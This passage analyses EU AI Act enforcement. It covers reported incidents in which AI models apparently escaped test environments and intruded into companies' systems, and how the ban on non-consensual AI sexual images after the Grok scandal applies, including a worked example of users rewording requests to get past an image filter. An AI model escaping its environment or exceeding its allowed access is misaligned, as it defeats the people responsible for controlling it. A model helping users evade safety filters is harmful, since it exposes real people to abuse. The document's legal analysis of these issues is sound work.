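Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed in October about whether the Act applies to these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test environment.

The companies have a strong textual argument. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, a developer would not have to report what an unreleased model did, however much damage it caused.

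This defence is much weaker for a model that is already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, Sol. If Sol was available in the EU at the time, the test took place after its release and the exemption does not apply to it. The European Commission also says in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that different stages of a model's development are not different models. A company that tests an improved version of a product may therefore be testing a model that is already on the market, but this argument would be weak for an entirely new model.

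The Commission can point to duties that begin before a new model is released. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, and the Code requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", though it repeats the exception for research.

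Article 2(8) also does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this term for planned, temporary tests meant to collect data, so it does not fit an accidental escape well, even one in which the model breaks into a real company's systems.

The Commission's case is therefore good for a model that was on sale but doubtful otherwise. This is a serious weakness in the law, since developers usually have their most capable model for some time before anyone else can use it. Legislators could fix it by applying the reporting duty from the start of a large training run and leaving the rest of the research exemption unchanged.

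Timing is another obstacle to a fine. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened after the duties in Article 55 took effect but before the fines in Article 101 did. The Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one the law provided at the time of an offence, and EU courts apply this principle to competition fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's poor risk assessment continued after 2 August, or that the company gave a misleading answer in October.

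*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies.

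### No known case about discrimination or privacy

None of the publicly known requests or inquiries is mainly about discrimination, privacy or free expression. The questions about copyright are a partial exception, because Article 17(2) of the Charter protects intellectual property, but they help authors and publishers rather than people harmed by biased models, such as jobseekers who are unfairly marked down.

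The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" among the systemic risks that providers must address, along with cyberattacks and loss of control.

The lack of a known rights case after four months is weak evidence that the AI Office is neglecting rights. Its unpublished questions about systemic risk may also cover discrimination, and it treats complaints as confidential. Most of the rules that protect people from biased hiring or welfare systems do not apply until December 2027, and national authorities will enforce most of them. Not all of those authorities are ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, as 高 reports from a European Parliament briefing.

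The reporting channels make a rights case less likely to reach the AI Office. If a model breaks into a company's systems, the company may notice and can complain publicly, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know which model the employer's software uses. The AI Office's public complaint tool covers only AI systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. If the hiring tool and its model come from different companies, the applicant generally has to go to a national authority.

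That other firm can complain about the model through a separate channel for companies that build on such models, but it would have to admit that its own product may discriminate. The third channel, for whistleblowers, may be more promising, because an employee of the model's developer could have seen internal test results that nobody outside the company has seen.

Without waiting for a complaint, the AI Office could use Article 91 to ask all signatories of the Code which risks to fundamental rights they dropped from further assessment, and to request the results of any discrimination tests. These questions would be no harder to answer than the ones about cybersecurity.

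### Critics and the Commission on the pace

Several groups wanted the Commission to act faster and more firmly. Soares reports that in July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response to the OpenAI intrusion as "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had called for active enforcement, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

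In November, three other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their computation use and test results.

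*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Engineers may speak more openly before lawyers get involved, and a company can correct a fault long before any fine would become final. The Commission also has reason to be careful with its first formal case, because the EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine and a badly prepared case could weaken later ones.

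The Commission also faces political pressure. Soares reports that when the EU decided to fine Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump complained that the EU was "robbing" US firms. No public evidence shows that this pressure has slowed the AI Office, but it gives the Commission another reason to prepare its cases carefully.

The Commission has not been especially slow so far. It sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so, and it followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Delays are more likely later in the process, because the rules set no deadline for completing an investigation. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years, by which time the model in question would almost certainly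 be obsolete.

The call for verification is the stronger criticism. As far as the public knows, the AI Office has relied on what companies tell it and has not used its power to evaluate a model. Following Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few providers would make evaluations more feasible, but if those evaluations covered only cyber risks, discrimination would get even less attention.

The Office could test for discrimination without moving many staff off security work. Running the paired-CV test from the Code example on five models would cost about $1,500. If those models are on sale, officials could run the test as ordinary customers, without requesting special access.

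## The ban on AI-made sexual images without consent

In late December 2025, seven months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* describes how users told Grok to undress women and girls in ordinary photographs, and how the results spread on X. No rule in the AI Act clearly covered this. The Act has specifically banned AI systems that make such images since 2 December 2026.

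### How many images, and of whom

Eunews reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexual images in eleven days, and puts the number showing children at 20,000. The estimate includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear and does not separate real people from invented ones, so the number of victims is unknown. Even if only one picture in a hundred showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be 30,000 pictures.

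Grok was only part of the problem. Euronews (2026) puts worldwide downloads of apps for deepfake pornography at more than 705 million. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one user may never open the app and another may use it to make images of a whole school class.

A smaller study gives a better idea of who the victims are. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. The count of 50 includes weaker traces, such as search results for pages that may never have contained a picture. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to an undressing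 tool next to a named person's biography or portrait.

### Why no existing rule clearly applied

Most disputes about rights under the Act involve weighing those rights against a legitimate interest, such as a welfare office's interest in finding errors or a bank's in judging whether a borrower will repay. Nobody has a comparable interest in a fake nude picture of a classmate. Making such a picture treats her as an object, which violates her dignity (Article 1 of the Charter), and interferes with her rights to private life and the protection of her personal data (Articles 7 and 8).

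The Act's original prohibitions cover other practices, such as social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities require the system to distort somebody's behaviour, whereas Grok made the images its users asked for. Annex III does not list image editors among the high-risk uses either. The duty to label deepfakes did not apply until August 2026, and a label would not have helped much, because a fake nude humiliates the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake.

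The rules on systemic risk came closer to covering these images. The Code of Practice mentions sexual images made without consent, but only as an example for providers to consider when they look for risks beyond the four it specifies. A provider could also argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Euronews dates the first popular undressing apps to 2017, years before any developer trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

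Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived "lacuna in the law". Criminal law will fill part of this gap. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing and then publishing sexual deepfakes if this is likely to cause serious harm. But member states have until June 2027 to comply, and the directive covers the people who publish the images, not the companies that supply the tools.

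The Commission therefore used the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks including gender-based violence. In January 2026 it opened formal proceedings against X over Grok. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Irish and British data protection authorities and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also opened formal investigations into AI-made sexual images.

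The Digital Services Act applied unusually well to X, because X had both the tool that made the images and the platform that spread them. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* points out that the law mainly addresses how such content spreads. It does little about a small website that makes a fake nude and delivers it only to the customer.

### The new wording

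The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, which predated the Grok scandal by a few weeks, contained no such ban. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The final wording of Article 5(1)(ba), in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, covers an AI system if three things are true of its output:

- It consists of "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that the system has generated or manipulated.
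- It shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or an identifiable person "engaged in sexually explicit activities".
- That person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

The ban does not cover cartoons, because they are not realistic, or pictures of invented adults. It also does not cover small edits to an existing picture, as long as they do not expose more of the person's intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity. A photographer can therefore correct the lighting in a nude portrait without asking the model again.

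Article 5 does not define "intimate parts". If a woman's breasts are visible through a wet shirt, the ban presumably applies. It is hard to say that a picture of her in an ordinary bikini shows her intimate parts, although she may feel just as humiliated by it. Many of the pictures in the Grok scandal, which led to the ban, showed women in ordinary bikinis, so the ban may not cover them.

A separate point, (bb), bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The definition of this material comes from an older directive on child sexual abuse and includes realistic images of children who do not exist. The only exception applies where national law provides a "without right" defence. The obvious way for developers to test a system's filter is to try to make the system produce such material, but doing so may itself be a crime. Whether a developer can run that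 test may therefore depend on the country where its testers work.

### What consent has to cover

The person in the picture must consent to "that generation or manipulation". Posting a holiday photo or sending a nude photo to a partner does not count as consent, because neither is agreement to a new sexual image.

The consent requirement is clear as a legal rule but hard to build into software, because the person who uploads a photo is often not the person in it. If the user ticks a box to confirm that everyone has agreed, that records only the user's claim. A company could ask the person in the photo for a live selfie and compare the two faces, but it would then be processing biometric data, which is subject to strict conditions under data protection law.

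Most providers of general tools will probably find it simpler to refuse to generate any such pictures of real people. That is safe for the company but also blocks uses that the law allows. For example, a surgeon who wants to show a consenting patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction might need a specialised product whose maker is willing to verify and record consent.

### Providers, private users and app stores

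The ban applies to anyone who places such a system on the EU market or puts it into service. It applies to users only if they are deployers and use the system to make this material. A magazine that retouches its covers with an image editor does not break the ban merely because someone else could misuse the same editor.

The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for a "personal non-professional activity", so the ban does not cover them. A schoolboy who uses a nudification app on a classmate's photo does not breach the AI Act, although he may breach criminal or data protection law. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) therefore overstates the ban's scope when it reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images.

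The answer is less clear if he posts the picture publicly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing personal data on the open internet is not a purely personal activity under data protection law. The AI Act uses different words, so a court might not extend that reasoning to it. If he sells the pictures, he would struggle to argue that his activity is personal.

Article 5 also does not directly address app stores. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a system in the Union, so a store that continues to offer another company's app is not clearly placing it on the market. The Commission is again relying on the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission requested information from Meta, Google Search, and Apple's and Google's app stores on the first day of the ban. It asked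 whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

National authorities and the AI Office share the enforcement of the ban. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems integrated into very large platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both categories. A national authority supervises an undressing app that a small firm has built on another company's model. In June, one national regulator told reporters that the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

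Anyone can complain to these authorities, and the Commission says people can also enforce the ban directly in court. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

### General tools and their safeguards

A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make these images. The provider of an app that advertises "remove her clothes" breaches the ban however good the app's filters are, and an authority can establish the breach by reading the advertisement.

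The second concerns tools with other purposes, such as image generators and face-swapping apps. Under Article 5(1a), such a tool is illegal if both of these conditions are met:

1. Its design, training or functions make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without "significant technical modification".
2. It lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

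A single image that nobody can reproduce is therefore not enough to bring a system under the ban. A provider is also not responsible if someone else retrains its model on pornography, since that is a significant modification. If that person then offers the result as an app, they become the provider. Open-source systems get no special treatment, but they raise a difficult case. Suppose a developer publishes an image generator with a good filter, and anyone can switch the filter off by deleting one line of code. Deleting that line is a technical modification, but it would be odd to call it significant.

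The ban may leave another gap because it covers AI systems, while many developers publish only a model's parameters. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the gateway sites and the misuse of such open-weight models.

The article does not list the safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples, and Paul, Weiss mentions training-data measures discussed in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus. The duty to correct misuse is probably the easiest to check, since an authority can compare the date of a complaint with the date of the fix. In January 2026, X first responded to the scandal by limiting Grok's image functions on the platform to paying subscribers. That may have reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them, so it would be hard to defend as an adequate correction today.

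"Reasonable" and "reliably" are also in tension, because a reasonable safeguard may sometimes fail, while a reliable one should fail very rarely. Article 5 doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Providers must already comply with the ban, though its official interpretation may change until the Commission adopts a final version.

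### "Significant harm" in the older prohibition

The older ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), is much more open-ended. It applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

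Almost every part of this requires judgement. Advertising also tries to influence decisions. If a chatbot flatters a lonely user into paying for a subscription, the effects could range from annoyance to debt and depression.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 made the prohibition easier to apply by explaining that harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether harm is significant, an authority should consider its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity and duration, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether they can recover. One of the guidelines' examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous habits, such as exercising excessively without rest or water, when some users can be expected to follow the advice and be seriously harmed.

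The examples help with clear cases, but the factors are less helpful with the flattering chatbot because they have no weights and no minimum. An authority could reasonably find that a €300 loss is significant for a pensioner and trivial for a lawyer. The developer has both as customers, though, and must decide about the product before it knows how much either will spend.

### An image editor with weak filters

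A hypothetical company makes an image editor that is popular for removing strangers from holiday photos. The editor's filter refuses requests containing certain words. Using photos of adult volunteers who have agreed to this use, testers send 1,000 differently worded requests to undress the person in the picture, and the editor carries out 100 of them.

The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) probably does not apply. The user is not deceived, and the woman in the photo has made no decision. The best argument that it applies concerns the people who see the picture. If a headteacher believes it is real and dismisses the woman, deception has led to a decision that seriously harms her, and the ban covers harm to "another person". But the user deceived the headteacher, and the editor only carried out an instruction, so it is doubtful that the system itself used a deceptive technique.

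Under the February 2025 guidelines, the harm from non-consensual sexual images would easily count as significant, since it is severe, psychological and hard to reverse. But the prohibition concerns distorted decisions, and clarifying "significant harm" cannot turn it into a rule about sexual images.

The new ban does not require proof of harm. The images are foreseeable, particularly after Grok, and users can produce them by rewording a request, which is not a technical modification. The images are also reproducible. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, a user who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that most determined users can get past within ten attempts does not reliably prevent these images, so the editor is very probably illegal.

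The company now installs a better filter, and the editor carries out only 5 of the 1,000 requests. A user who tries ten times has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If users make 20,000 attempts a month, the number of fake nudes falls from 2,000 to 100. People can disagree about whether that is reliable enough. A regulator might accept it if the company also blocks repeat offenders and quickly repairs reported weaknesses, but each of the 100 pictures may still show a real person.

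The company could make the filter stricter, but it would then block more harmless edits. If it refused 1% of 5 million harmless edits a month, that would be 50,000 refusals, including attempts to improve a beach photo or a picture of a newborn. The word "reasonable" may allow a company to raise this drawback, but it should not count for much, because a refused edit is a small annoyance, while a fake nude can harm someone for years.

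| Question | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Sexual images, Article 5(1)(ba) |
|---|---|---|
| What must the system do? | Use techniques that distort someone's decision | Make a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person without consent |
| Must the authority show harm? | Yes, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it | No |
| Which words leave most room for judgement? | "Materially", "appreciably", "significant" | "Reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" |
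| Is the editor with the weak filter legal? | Probably | Very probably not |
| Is the editor with the better filter legal? | Probably | Unclear |

### Is a specific ban better?

For purpose-built apps, the specific ban is clearly better. The provider cannot avoid it with a risk assessment, and the authority does not have to find a victim and prove how the image affected her life. For general tools, some judgement remains, but it is narrower than under Article 9 because the company does not decide which risks to fundamental rights society accepts. It has to prevent one kind of output, and an authority can test whether it does.

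The main drawback is that somebody has to suffer the harm before legislators name it. The ban came eleven months after the scandal, which is very fast for EU law, but undressing apps had been around for years. McNamara said of the ban that "now we are stopping it at source", which is true only of future images.

The ban is also limited to images that show intimate parts or sexual activity. The same image editor could remove a Muslim woman's headscarf or put a colleague in a concentration camp uniform. Either picture could be a serious attack on the person's dignity, but the ban would not cover it. If such pictures become common, legislators will have to amend the Act again.

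A general ban on AI systems that seriously violate human dignity would have covered Grok from the start and would cover the headscarf too. But a developer could not know in advance which satirical or merely tasteless pictures it had to block, and could face a fine of 7% of turnover for guessing wrong. Article 49 of the Charter also requires that people can tell from the law which conduct is punishable, and a company could invoke this principle against a large fine. A specific ban is therefore the better choice for this harm, provided that the Commission watches for similar harms. Article 112 requires it to review the list of prohibitions every year.

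Shultz and colleagues find most of the harm on small and often offshore sites, where enforcement will be hardest. They want due-diligence duties for the businesses these sites depend on, such as app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. This may be more effective than pursuing each site, because an operator can open a new site in a day but will find it harder to replace a payment provider.

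The ban does not remove pictures that already exist. Shultz and colleagues point out that the Digital Omnibus, the Digital Services Act and data protection law set no fixed deadline for platforms to take them down. The United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.
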